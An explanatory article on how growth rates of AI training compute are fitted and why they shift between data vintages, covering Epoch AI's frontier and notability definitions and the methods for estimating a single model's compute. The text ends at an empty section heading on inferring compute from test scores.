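# Why retrospective estimates of AI input trends get revised

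## What the input trends measure and how growth rates are fitted

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. (FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs per second.) The standard figures come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a large public database of AI models. Epoch AI estimates that training AlexNet, the image classifier that drew wide attention to deep learning in 2012, took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. It estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a billion times as much.

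Researchers fit growth rates to figures like these, and the best-known result is that training compute grows by a factor of 4 to 5 a year. These rates can change after publication, even though they describe the past. Many entries in the databases are estimates, and maintainers correct old entries, add older models they had missed, and sometimes change the rules for what to count.

### Why compute, and who keeps the records

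Forecasters track compute partly because they can measure it. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* named algorithms, data and compute as three drivers of AI progress and noted that the first two are hard to track. It measured the compute used to train a single model, rather than chip speed or data center size, because OpenAI considered that number the most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are.

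In 2024 Epoch AI attributed about two-thirds of the previous decade's performance gains in language models to larger scale, and called compute the best available predictor of broad capabilities. It also checked whether a constant growth rate could reproduce the training compute of later models. GPT-3, released in May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Growth of 4x/year from that point gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and 5x/year gives 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 was 2 × 10²⁵. The test is weakened by the fact that the fit behind the 4–5x range already included GPT-4. With only models released before GPT-3, the same method gives 3.2x/year for notable models (those that pass tests of importance such as citations or use) and 6.9x/year for frontier models (the largest at their release). At those rates, a March 2023 model would take between about 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵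 FLOP.

Later work builds on the published growth rates, so any error in the original fit carries over into it. Within two months of the publication of OpenAI's trend, Carey (2018) asked in *Interpreting AI compute trends* how long it could last. Lohn and Musser concluded in *AI and Compute*, a Georgetown University policy brief, that growth at that rate could not continue for long. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* takes about 4x/year as its baseline, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) opens with the 4–5x figure.

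OpenAI based its trend on 15 systems. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) used 123, going back to 1952, and split the history into a period of slow growth before about 2010, a period of fast growth after it, and a separate trend for very large models from late 2015. Epoch AI's database began as the dataset for that paper. It held over 3,000 models in September 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, and Epoch AI now reports over 3,500. Each regression uses far fewer, because many models lack a compute estimate or do not count as notable.

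### Fitting the line

The usual method is a log-linear fit. It takes the base-10 logarithm of each model's training compute C, writes each release date as a number of years t, and finds the straight line

log₁₀ C = a + b·t

that minimizes the sum of squared vertical distances to the points. The slope b is the growth in orders of magnitude (OOM, factors of ten) per year. Raising ten to the power b gives the growth rate, g = 10ᵇ, and the doubling time in months is 12 × log₁₀ 2 ÷ b, or about 3.61 ÷ b.

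Five large language models from Epoch AI's list of notable models are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Model | Release | Years after GPT-3 | Training compute (FLOP) | log₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | 0 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 23.49 |
| PaLM | 4 Apr 2022 | 1.85 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 24.40 |
| GPT-4 | 15 Mar 2023 | 2.80 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 25.32 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 6 Dec 2023 | 3.52 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 25.70 |
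| Grok 4 | 9 Jul 2025 | 5.11 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 26.70 |

The average date is 2.66 years after GPT-3 and the average logarithm is 25.12. Each model's difference from the average date is multiplied by its difference from the average logarithm, and the five products add up to 9.32. The squared differences from the average date add up to 14.52. Dividing the first sum by the second gives b = 0.642 OOM/year, which is 4.4x/year or a doubling every 5.6 months. PaLM used about 60% of the compute that the line predicts for its date, and GPT-4 used about 30% more than the line predicts. A line drawn only from GPT-3 to Grok 4 would give 4.2x/year, because it leaves out the three models in between. Five hand-picked models are no basis for a trend, but the procedure is the same for several hundred.

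The trend line is fitted to the logarithm of compute because compute spans many orders of magnitude. Grok 4 used ten times as much compute as any other model in the table, so it would almost entirely determine a line fitted to raw FLOP. With logarithms, a model at twice the trend counts as much as a model at half of it.

Sources report the slope in different units, so comparing rates usually means converting them. A doubling time of d months corresponds to growth of 2 to the power 12/d per year, so OpenAI's 3.4 months is about 11.5x/year. Similarly, 4.4x/year is a doubling every 5.6 months and 5x/year is one every 5.2 months. Converting from rounded slopes can hide such differences. Sevilla and colleagues give 0.7 OOM/year beside their 5.6 months, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026, gives 0.7 OOM/year beside 5.2 months. Converting 0.7 OOM/year gives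 5x/year in both cases, but the difference between 4.4x and 5x/year compounds to almost a factor of two over five years.

A fitted slope also needs an interval to show its uncertainty. Sevilla and colleagues used a bootstrap. They drew 1,000 random samples from their list of models, refitted the line to each, and took the middle 95% of the results. To allow for errors in the compute estimates, they also multiplied each model's compute by a random factor between one half and two. Their interval for the 2010–2022 doubling time runs from 5.0 to 6.2 months.

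That is a narrow interval for data with so much scatter. Epoch AI's list dates two language models, Seq2Seq LSTM and SPN-4+KN5, four days apart in September 2014, and the first used more than a thousand times as much compute as the second. Epoch AI's regression line, fitted to 428 models, accounts for 60% of the variance in log compute. The interval describes the uncertainty in the slope, not the range in which the next model is likely to fall. It also doesn't account for changes to the list. If Epoch AI later adds two hundred models, or finds that its estimates for the largest ones are all too high or all too low, the new slope can fall outside the old interval even if all the arithmetic was correct.

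### The published rates

The main published figures, in common units, are these:

| Published | Source | Models | Period | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | OpenAI | Well-known results with high compute for their time | 2012–2018 | 11.5x/year | 3.4 months |
| 2022 | Sevilla and colleagues | 98 milestone models | 2010–2022 | 4.4x/year (95%: 3.8–5.3) | 5.6 months |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | Notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1x/year (90%: 3.7–4.6) | 5.9 months |
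| 2024 | Epoch AI | Frontier models (top 10) | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3x/year (90%: 4.9–5.7) | 5.0 months |
| Nov 2026 | Epoch AI | Frontier language models (top 5) | Since 2020 | 5x/year (90%: 4–6) | 5.2 months |

Small gaps between these growth rates become large over a forecasting horizon. Over five years, growth of 4.1x per year compounds to a factor of about 1,200, and growth of 5.3x per year to about 4,200.

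No two rows in the growth-rate column cover the same models over the same years, so the column can't be read as a history in which growth collapsed after 2018 and then partly recovered. Epoch AI's page on the trend since 2010 even has two rates, 4.4x/year in its opening sentence and 4.7x/year (4.3–5.2) in its table of results. The 4.4x figure was already on the database's page in September 2025, so Epoch AI may have rerun the regression on newer data without updating the sentence.

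### Vintages, revisions and four reasons for a difference

OpenAI's estimate of the doubling time changed soon after publication. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) quoted the analysis on 17 May 2018 with a doubling time of 3.5 months, and Carey still used 3.5 months in July. OpenAI's page now gives 3.4 months, which raises the annual growth rate for the same period from 10.8x to 11.5x.

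Economists have dealt with this problem for decades, and their vocabulary applies here. Croushore and Stark (2001), in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, call the data available at a particular date a vintage. They collected old vintages of American economic statistics and compared their figures for the same years. Business investment from late 1989 to late 1994 grew 5.7% a year in the 1995 vintage but only 2.7% a year in the 1999 vintage, largely because the government had changed how it weighted the components of investment.

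A revision is a change between vintages in data about the past. For AI data, that has to cover changes in which models are included and how terms are defined, as well as changes in value. The Inter-Secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *A Taxonomy for Communicating Economic Statistics Releases, Products and Product Updates* defines a revision more narrowly, as the numerical difference between two vintages of the same data point. That definition works for GDP, where every quarter has a figure, but it misses the change when a 2016 model is added to an AI database for the first time, because the model has no earlier value to subtract.

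Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) says the downloadable database file updates daily, so new vintages appear quickly. For the GPT-3 exercise above, Epoch AI used the 2024 vintage and kept only models released before June 2020. But a forecaster in June 2020 would have had a different and much shorter list.

Two published growth rates can differ for four reasons: new events, a different set of models, re-estimated entries, and changed definitions. Only the first is a change in the world rather than in how the trend is measured. If models released after the first estimate fall above or below the old trend line, the trend itself may have changed. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated growth since February 2022 separately and found a rate of 4.4x/year, with a 90% interval from 1.5x to 11.8x. That interval is so wide that two years of releases seem to be too little data to show much about whether the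 trend changed.

Fitted growth rates can change with the set of models, even when the years stay the same. The notable and frontier rates from 2024 use the same database and period but differ by more than 1x/year because the frontier fit keeps only the largest models. Trackers also add old models over time. Epoch AI's list of notable models with compute estimates now has over 100 entries from 2010 to 2018 alone, more than Sevilla and colleagues had for all of 2010–2022.

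Re-estimation changes the compute estimate for a model already in the dataset. For Seq2Seq, a 2014 translation model, OpenAI calculated about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP from the model's design and 8 × 10¹⁸ from the hardware and training time. Epoch AI's entry is 5.6 × 10¹⁹, at least seven times as high. The OpenAI and Epoch AI estimates agree closely for most of the other models that OpenAI worked through.

Changing a definition changes the quantity being measured. In economics, the headline measure of American output switched from gross national product to gross domestic product in the early 1990s. In AI, researchers have to decide whether the training compute of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system, includes the compute used to simulate the games it learned from.

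Statistical agencies classify revisions in a similar way. The Inter-Secretariat Working Group on National Accounts recommends that they break each revision down by source, using categories that include concepts, methods, coverage and source data. *Undertaking Revisions and Real-Time Data Analysis using the OECD Main Economic Indicators* (McKenzie, 2006) lists seven causes, including late survey responses, corrected errors and new definitions. Neither list includes new events, since a figure for a new quarter does not revise an old one. But new releases and corrections to old entries both affect a growth rate fitted over many years.

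The effect of using a different dataset can sometimes be separated from the effect of covering a longer period. Sevilla and colleagues refitted their own data to roughly OpenAI's period, September 2012 to December 2017, and got a doubling time of 3.7 months, against OpenAI's 3.4. Extending the period to February 2022 lengthened it to 5.7 months. In annual terms, switching datasets lowers the growth rate from 11.5x to about 9.5x, and adding four years lowers it from 9.5x to 4.3x. On this reading, most of the gap reflects a real slowdown after 2017. Sevilla and colleagues preferred another explanation, that OpenAI's trend line had mixed a few models that used exceptionally large amounts of compute with ordinary ones. When they removed those models, the doubling time was 4.5 months before the end of 2017 and 4.2 months after it, which shows no slowdown. The refit to OpenAI's period used only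 31 models, and its interval, 2.8 to 6.2 months, includes both 3.4 and 5.7.

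## Which models are counted: notable, frontier and large-scale

Epoch AI sorts the models in its database under three labels. Epoch AI's *Records*, the page that documents the database's fields, gave these counts in late November 2026, out of 3,731 models in total:

| Label | Test | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Notable | Meets at least one criterion, such as a state-of-the-art result, many citations, wide use, high training cost or historical significance | 1,128 |
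| Frontier | Among the top 5 by training compute at release | 138 |
| Large-scale | Training compute over 10²³ FLOP | 521, including possible cases |

A model can be notable, frontier and large-scale at once. GPT-3 is on the notable list, used more compute than any model before it, and passed 10²³ FLOP.

People sometimes use one label in place of another. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), uses the notable list to examine where "frontier AI models" come from, although that list is about eight times as long as the frontier one. The term "large-scale" now refers to a fixed threshold, but in the 2022 paper by Sevilla and colleagues it meant a model far above the average of its time. The ten-month doubling time in that paper therefore doesn't describe the models on today's large-scale list.

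### Distance from the average, or rank

Sevilla and colleagues sorted models by how far they stood above their contemporaries. For each model they computed a Z-score,

Z = (log₁₀ C − m) ÷ s

where C is the model's training compute, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of log compute among systems published within two years of it. From 2016 on, a model with a Z-score of 0.76 or more counted as large-scale. If log compute follows a normal distribution, about 22% of models clear that bar. The cutoff came from judgment. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the unusually large models by eye, and then looked for a value that would select them automatically.

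In 2024 Epoch AI replaced this rule with the running top 10. A model counts as frontier if fewer than ten earlier models used more compute. It keeps the label afterwards, so GPT-3 is still a frontier model even though Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute.

Epoch AI also applied the old rule to the new data, which isolates the effect of the definition. From 2010 to May 2024, the old rule gives growth of 3.7x/year (90% interval 3.4–4.0x) and the new rule gives 5.3x/year (4.9–5.7x), with no overlap between the intervals.

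Over five years, growth of 3.7x/year compounds to about 690-fold and 5.3x/year to about 4,200-fold, a sixfold difference. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, training compute would reach 10²⁹ FLOP in July 2029 at the slower rate and in September 2028 at the faster one.

The choice between the two rules determines whether the largest models appear to have pulled away from the rest. Notable models as a whole grew 4.1x/year over the same period. At 5.3x/year, frontier models' lead over the typical notable model would have widened by a factor of more than 30 in 14 years, while at 3.7x/year it would have shrunk to about a quarter of its initial size. Epoch AI's headline range of 4–5x/year depends partly on this choice, since rates of 3.7x and 4.1x for the two main series would have supported an estimate closer to 4x.

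Epoch AI says it prefers the running top 10 because it is simpler, less sensitive to outliers and low-compute models, and closer to what its researchers intuitively consider a frontier model. The last reason is the weakest, since Sevilla and colleagues had also chosen the 0.76 cutoff to match their intuition.

A single outlier can disqualify other models when the threshold depends on the mean and standard deviation. For example, suppose ten models from the same period have log compute from 20 to 22.25 in steps of 0.25. Their mean is 21.1 and their standard deviation is 0.72, so the threshold at Z = 0.76 is about 21.7, and three models exceed it. Adding a model at 25 raises the mean to 21.5 and the standard deviation to 1.3, which raises the threshold to about 22.5. Only the new model now qualifies. A rule that selected the top three models would have dropped just one of the original three.

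Small models can distort the old rule in the other direction. If a tracker adds many of them, the average falls and mid-sized models start to qualify as large. A top-10 list changes only if one of them is large enough to join it. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) used the top 10 to measure growth in training costs for this reason. It notes that data about models outside the frontier affect any rule based on quantiles or distance from a trend, whereas a ranking depends only on whether the dataset includes the frontier models.

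The old rule also makes the record less stable. Its window covers models published after the one in question as well as before it, so later releases can change a model's status. With a running ranking, only a correction or a late addition to the older data can change it.

### Why N matters less than the type of rule

The "10" in the top 10 is arbitrary, so Epoch AI repeated the fit with other values of N. These are some of the results for 2010 to May 2024:

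| Models in the running top | Growth rate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.32x/year | 4.85–5.76 |
| 10 | 5.27x/year | 4.83–5.67 |
| 11 (lowest) | 5.15x/year | 4.75–5.59 |
| 17 (highest) | 5.44x/year | 4.95–5.95 |
| 20 | 5.43x/year | 5.00–5.89 |

Over five years, the lowest of these rates compounds to about 3,600-fold growth and the highest to about 4,800-fold, a difference of about a third. By comparison, the two types of rule differ by a factor of six.

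Epoch AI also found no statistically significant difference in slope between the top 5, 10 and 15 models when it broke down the growth in frontier training compute since 2018 into more chips, faster chips and longer training. The breakdown varied a little more, with larger numbers of chips accounting for about 48% of the growth in the top 5 and 40% in the top 10. The 2024 cost paper also found similar growth in costs for the top 3, 5, 10 and 20.

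Changing N, the number of top models counted, has little effect on the slope of the fitted line. Moving from the top 5 to the top 10 adds smaller models, which lowers the line, but if those models are smaller by about the same factor every year, the slope stays about the same. The lists also share many models, since the top 10 includes every model in the top 5.

N can still be too small. With N = 1, the list contains only record-setting models, and Sevilla and colleagues cautioned against fitting trends to those because outliers are likely to dominate. The published test starts at N = 5.

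The old rule was about as stable when its cutoff changed. Sevilla and colleagues lowered the cutoff from 0.76 to 0.54, which increased the number of large-scale models between 2016 and 2022 from 20 to 32. The estimated doubling time rose from 10.3 to 11.6 months, which means estimated growth fell from 2.2x to 2.0x per year. This sensitivity test shows that the result doesn't depend much on the exact cutoff, but it can't show whether a different type of rule would give the same result.

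A threshold set by rank moves with the largest models, which can move further above the average simply because there are more models. It can therefore rise faster than a threshold set at 0.76 standard deviations above the average, which moves with the average.

Suppose that average compute grows 4x/year, that models scatter normally around the average with a constant standard deviation of 1.5 OOM, and that the number of models released each year rises from 10 to 100 over a decade. The largest model is typically 1.54 standard deviations above the average when there are 10 models and 2.51 when there are 100. The gap between the largest model and the average therefore grows by about 1.45 OOM over the decade, or 0.145 OOM/year, so the largest models' compute grows 5.6x/year. The bar at 0.76 standard deviations above the average still rises 4x/year.

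In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) counted about 450 notable models with compute estimates from 2010 to 2024, of which 296 came from 2017–2023. Some of the increase in later years may reflect better coverage of those years.

The treatment of early models probably contributes too. When the 2024 cost paper selected models by their distance from the compute trend, it got a flatter cost trend than with any other method. The paper attributes this to the rule imposing an artificially flat floor and leaving out many earlier models. A ranking includes more of them, because in the early 2010s a model needed little compute to be among the ten largest so far. Those small early models lower the left end of the trend line and make it steeper. No one has published how much each mechanism contributes to the gap between 3.7x and 5.3x.

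### Top 10 or top 5

Epoch AI has used both values of N. Its dated pages define a frontier model as follows:

| Date | Source | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Epoch AI, analysis of compute trends | Top 10 at release |
| 18 September 2025 | Epoch AI, data page | Top 10 at release |
| April 2026 | Epoch AI, data page | Top 10 at release |
| June 2026 | Epoch AI, documentation | Top 10 at release |
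| Late July 2026 | Epoch AI, data page | Top 10 at release |
| Late November 2026 | Epoch AI, data page | Top 5 at release |

The definitions in the table overlapped in time, because some analyses were already using the top 5 while the data page defined frontier as the top 10. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, online by August 2025, selected the 42 language models from 2020 or later that were in the top 5 at publication. The Trends in AI dashboard also uses the top 5.

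None of these pages dates the change on the data page. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the criterion for the frontier label "was clarified" on 2 May 2025 but does not describe the clarification.

Based on the 2024 test, narrowing the frontier definition from the top 10 models to the top 5 should change the long-run growth rate by about 1%. It has a much larger effect on any figure that depends on which models count as frontier. A model that ranks seventh at its release counts only under the top-10 definition, so the number of frontier models per year or per country could fall sharply with no change in what developers released.

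### What a fixed threshold does to a slope

Unlike the frontier label, the large-scale label has a fixed threshold of 10²³ FLOP. A model above that threshold in 2020 was close to the largest in the world, but a model above it today could be thousands of times smaller than the largest.

A growth rate fitted to such a list would be accurate for the models on it but too low for the frontier. Suppose the largest model starts at the threshold and grows by 0.7 OOM a year, and that each year's models are spread evenly, in log terms, between the threshold and the largest. The average is then always halfway between the two. Because the threshold is fixed, the average grows by only 0.35 OOM a year, or 2.2x/year, while the frontier grows 5x/year.

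Fixed thresholds are more useful for counting models, and regulators need such counts. The EU's AI Act places extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Kumar and Manning projected how many models would exceed that threshold by the end of each year, and their median projection rises from 45 in 2025 to 165 in 2028. They also tried a moving threshold, which counts models within one order of magnitude of the largest training run so far. With that threshold, the median stays at 14 to 16 new models a year.

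Epoch AI made a similar projection for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The first such model in its dataset was Grok-3, in February 2025, and Epoch expected around 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Such a count grows both because the frontier rises and because more developers follow behind it, so it can't replace a growth rate for compute.

### Language models catching up

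Models can also be selected by field. In the 2022 dataset, the training compute of language models doubled every 4.8 months (5.7x/year) between 2009 and 2022, while that of vision models grew 4x/year. The 2024 analysis found a much higher rate for notable language models, 9.5x/year between June 2017 and May 2024, with a 90% interval from 7.4x to 12.2x. Epoch AI began that series with the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, because it had only 21 estimates for earlier language models.

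At 9.5x/year, compute grows about 77,000-fold in five years. Epoch AI doesn't recommend extrapolating that rate, because it attributes much of the growth to language models catching up. Early language models used far less compute than the largest AI systems of their time, such as those that played games. As the field gained popularity, developers scaled language models up until they were the largest AI systems, and after that they could grow only as fast as the frontier.

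The fast rate had to end once the models caught up with the frontier. If a group of models starts 30 times below the frontier and reaches it in three years, its annual growth factor must be 3.1 times the frontier's. If the frontier grows 5x/year, the group grows about 15x/year until it catches up and 5x/year afterwards. A single trend line drawn through both periods gives a rate in between that matches neither.

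To look for a change in the growth rate, Epoch AI took the running top 10 among language models. A single line fitted to these gives 10x/year, about the same as for all notable language models, so selecting the largest models did not lower the rate. Allowing the slope to change partway gave a lower rate of 5.0x/year after the change (interval 3.1x to 7.3x). The best estimate for the date of the change is June 2020 (interval April 2019 to December 2021), close to the release of GPT-3.

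There is good evidence for a break, since a line with a change of slope outperformed a single straight line in 98% of the resampled datasets. The growth rate after the break is less certain. A version that also allows a sudden jump in 2020 fits about equally well and gives 6.7x/year, and Epoch AI accepts that the data are consistent with growth of up to 7x/year. There was no robust sign of a slowdown among all notable language models, as opposed to the top 10. This is consistent with the catch-up explanation, because many smaller language models would still have been below the frontier after 2020.

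The choice of models also affects estimates for a single company. Using each company's own running top 10, Epoch AI found growth of 5.3x/year at OpenAI, 4.9x at Google DeepMind and 7.1x at Meta AI. Counting only OpenAI's flagship GPT models roughly doubles its rate, to 10.9x/year. That estimate rests on five models and has an interval of 4.0x to 62.6x, so it is of little use for forecasting, but a reader who plots only the best-known models would get a similar rate.

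### The changing test for notability

The notable list is the basis for many of Epoch AI's trends, and its criteria have changed more than the definition of frontier has. A state-of-the-art result, significant use and historical significance have each been enough to qualify since 2022, with some changes in wording. The other tests have shifted:

| Source | Citations | Training cost | Room for judgment |
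|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 paper | Over 1,000 | No test | Subjective selection for models from 2020 onward |
| Database guide, early 2024 | Over 1,000 | No test | None stated |
| Criteria as of April 2025 | Over 1,000 | Over $1 million | None stated |
| Documentation, June 2026 | Over 5,000 | Over $1 million, or 1% of the costliest model if that is more | Staff may add models of equal notability |

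The early 2024 criteria come from Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, and Kumar and Manning quote the April 2025 version. The latest version comes from *Inclusion*, a page of the database's documentation. The changelog doesn't date the changes to the citation and cost tests. Epoch AI's data page didn't reflect all of these changes in late November 2026, when it still gave the citation threshold as 1,000. Anyone reproducing a trend should therefore filter on the notability field in the downloaded file rather than apply the criteria from a web page.

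A higher citation threshold could make the trend line steeper or flatter. Sevilla and colleagues considered the reverse case, in which a dataset adds more of the less-cited papers. Such papers tend to report smaller experiments. If they are spread evenly over the years, they lower the trend line without changing its slope. If most of them are recent, they lower the recent end of the line and reduce the fitted growth rate. Raising the threshold removes such papers, so it would steepen the line if most of the excluded models are recent and flatten it if most are old. Recent models are more likely to miss the threshold because citations take years to build up, but many of them can still qualify through cost, use or performance.

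The cost test has a clearer effect, because it selects for compute almost directly. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 2-70B, a language model Meta released in July 2023, cost $1.1 million to train, just above the $1 million floor, and used about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. The floor therefore corresponded to roughly that much compute at the time. GPT-4, released four months earlier, used about 26 times as much.

The 1% clause sets the floor once the costliest model passes $100 million. The 2024 cost paper estimated GPT-4's cost at $40 million, counting energy and the share of the hardware's value that the training run used up. It found that the cost of frontier models had grown 2.4x/year since 2016. At that rate, the costliest model would pass $100 million around the spring of 2024 and reach $1 billion by the start of 2027, when the floor would be $10 million. A model that cost as much as Llama 2-70B would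 then be far too cheap to qualify through this test.

A floor like this ties the growth of the notable list to the growth of the frontier. If a dollar buys the same amount of compute for every developer at a given time, then 1% of the highest cost means 1% of the highest compute. The floor is always two orders of magnitude below the largest model:

log₁₀ C(floor) = log₁₀ C(largest) − 2

When the largest model grows by 0.7 OOM in a year, the floor rises by the same amount, so the models that qualify on cost lie in a band of constant width between the floor and the largest model. If they are spread across the band in the same way each year, their average also rises by 0.7 OOM, or 5x/year.

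With the flat $1 million floor, the band between the floor and the frontier widens every year. The floor in FLOP rises only as fast as the amount of compute a dollar buys, which Epoch AI currently estimates is growing by 0.17 OOM a year. If models are spread evenly between that floor and a frontier rising by 0.7 OOM a year, their average grows by about 0.44 OOM, or 2.7x, a year. The same releases would therefore appear to grow nearly twice as fast under the 1% clause as under the flat floor.

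This reasoning assumes that the clause compares each model with the most expensive one when that model was released. The documentation's wording, "the most expensive model trained to date", could also mean the most expensive model when staff apply the test. In that case, a single high cost threshold would apply to models from every year and would rise with each new record, so older models that had qualified only because of their cost would drop off the list.

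Models can still qualify in other ways, so the list is less closely tied to the frontier than the formula suggests. For example, a small model with a state-of-the-art result is notable whatever it cost. But the list already leaned towards large models before the 1% clause. Kumar and Manning point out that most models near 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 probably met at least one criterion, while models near 10²² FLOP were far less likely to.

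Tying the notable list more closely to the frontier also weakens a common argument for the headline figure. In 2024 Epoch AI supported its range of 4–5x/year partly by showing that notable models and frontier models had grown at similar rates. The two series shared their largest models but were at least partly independent, because the notable list had no cost test. If a later comparison uses a notable list with a floor fixed at 1% of the frontier, some of the agreement will come from that rule.

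The cost test also needs a cost estimate, and only 225 of the 3,731 entries had one in November 2026. For most models, staff have to judge whether the training run was expensive enough from rougher evidence, usually starting with an estimate of its compute.

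## How one model's training compute is estimated

The frontier ranking and the cost test both require a compute figure for each model. Some developers publish one. Inflection AI reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its language model Inflection-2, and Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1-405B. For other models, Epoch AI's staff estimate the figure using three methods described in *Estimation*, part of the database's documentation. If they know the model's size and the amount of training data, they count the arithmetic operations. If they don't, they calculate compute from the hardware and the length of the training run. When the developer has disclosed too little for either calculation, staff infer compute from the model's test scores.

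### Counting the operations

For a language model, the count is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the values inside the model that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training, counting repeats.

In the forward pass, the computer processes a token by multiplying an input by each parameter and adding the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that this backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass because, for each layer, the computer has to calculate how the error depends on the layer's parameters and on its inputs. Each of these calculations takes about as many operations as the layer's forward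 pass. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

Meta trained Llama 2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²), or 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

The formula is an approximation that is less accurate for some designs. Epoch AI calculated the training compute of the original 2017 Transformer layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, about 38% more, mainly because some 62 million of the model's 213 million parameters are in tables used only to look up values. Such tables make up a much smaller share of a large model. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so N must count only those. Papers also differ on whether to count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation or two, and Epoch AI counts it as two.

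Mistakes in the layer formulas can matter far more. Epoch AI's guide includes an invented image-processing model whose first layer applies 16 filters, each 5 × 5 × 5, to a 400 × 400 image with five channels. The layer has 640,000 outputs, each requiring 125 multiplications and 125 additions, so it takes 1.6 × 10⁸ FLOP per image. The guide gives 1.0 × 10¹² because it uses the size of the image in place of the size of the filter. Correcting this lowers the total for the training run from 7.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to about 1.1 × 10¹⁶, a factor of 700. No entry depends on the invented model, but the table of formulas in the current documentation has the same error.

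Counting also requires knowing N and D, and ByteDance hasn't published either for Doubao-pro, a 2024 language model. According to the notes in *Compute-intensive models*, a table of Epoch AI's entries, staff took the parameter count of 500 billion from an online post. For the token count, they took 10% of a figure of 500 terabytes of training data and assumed it was all text, which gave 8.35 trillion tokens. These two numbers give an estimate of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table marks the entry as speculative, but Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP marks the same figure as high-precision, apparently because it came from a parameter count and a dataset size.

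### Calculating from the hardware

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for one chip. Utilization is the share of that speed that the training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another.

Llama 2-70B took 1,720,320 hours of chip time on Nvidia's A100, which has a peak speed of about 312 trillion FLOP/s. With a utilization of 40%, Epoch AI gets

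1,720,320 × 3,600 × (3.1184 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 = 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP

Counting gave a figure about 9% higher. That is about as close as two independent estimates get, and it required detailed disclosure. The database lists a utilization of 41.9% for this model, which would give 8.1 × 10²³. Meta's paper also gives a total of 3.3 million chip-hours for the whole Llama 2 family, and using that total for the 70B model alone would nearly double the compute estimate.

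Utilization is often the weakest input. The database records the usual measure of it for only 63 of its 3,731 models. Epoch AI considers 30–50% typical for large training runs, and its guide lists reported values of 25% for GPT-3, 39% for Google's translation model GShard and 56.5% for Google's chatbot model LaMDA. If staff assume 30% for a run that achieved 50%, their compute estimate will be 40% too low.

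Changing the assumed utilization changes a model's compute estimate, even without new evidence about the model. OpenAI wrote that the largest version of ImageGPT it had documented took roughly 2,500 days of chip time on Nvidia's V100. At 30% utilization, that is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, the figure in Epoch AI's documentation. An older spreadsheet of training costs lists 8.9 × 10²¹, which matches the same calculation at 33%.

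A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. MedBERT's developers trained the medical language model for a week on one V100 but didn't report the format or whether they used the chip's specialized matrix units. Epoch AI says these missing details could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

Even the number of chips can be ambiguous. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned to play the video game StarCraft II, consisted of 12 agents, and DeepMind reported training each for 44 days on 32 third-generation TPUs, Google's own AI chips. A contributor to an online forum assumed a speed of 420 trillion FLOP/s per TPU and 33% utilization, and estimated the total at 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP. A reader pointed out that 420 trillion FLOP/s is the speed of a four-chip board, not a single chip. If DeepMind meant 32 chips, the total is about 6 × 10²²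 FLOP.

DeepMind's wording allows either reading. The Register (2019) reported that AlphaStar needed 384 TPUs (12 × 32) with eight cores each. Those would be boards, since each chip has two cores. Epoch AI's table now lists 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which happens to be the geometric mean of the two readings. The older spreadsheet still lists 2.0 × 10²³.

An earlier forum estimate of AlphaStar's training compute was much higher, at 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It used DeepMind's first announcement, which described 14 days of training with 16 TPUs per agent, and assumed that all 600 agents in the final pool had trained for the full 14 days. DeepMind added agents during training, so most trained for less time. The announcement also described an earlier version of the system. Estimates based on public statements about AlphaStar differ by a factor of 40.

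The same mix-up may affect models whose developers don't name their hardware. For those, Epoch AI's guide recommends using the average peak speed of the hardware in papers from the same year. Its average for 16-bit formats is 420 trillion FLOP/s in both 2019 and 2020, which is exactly the speed of a four-chip TPU board and more than three times that of a V100.

### Inferring compute from test scores

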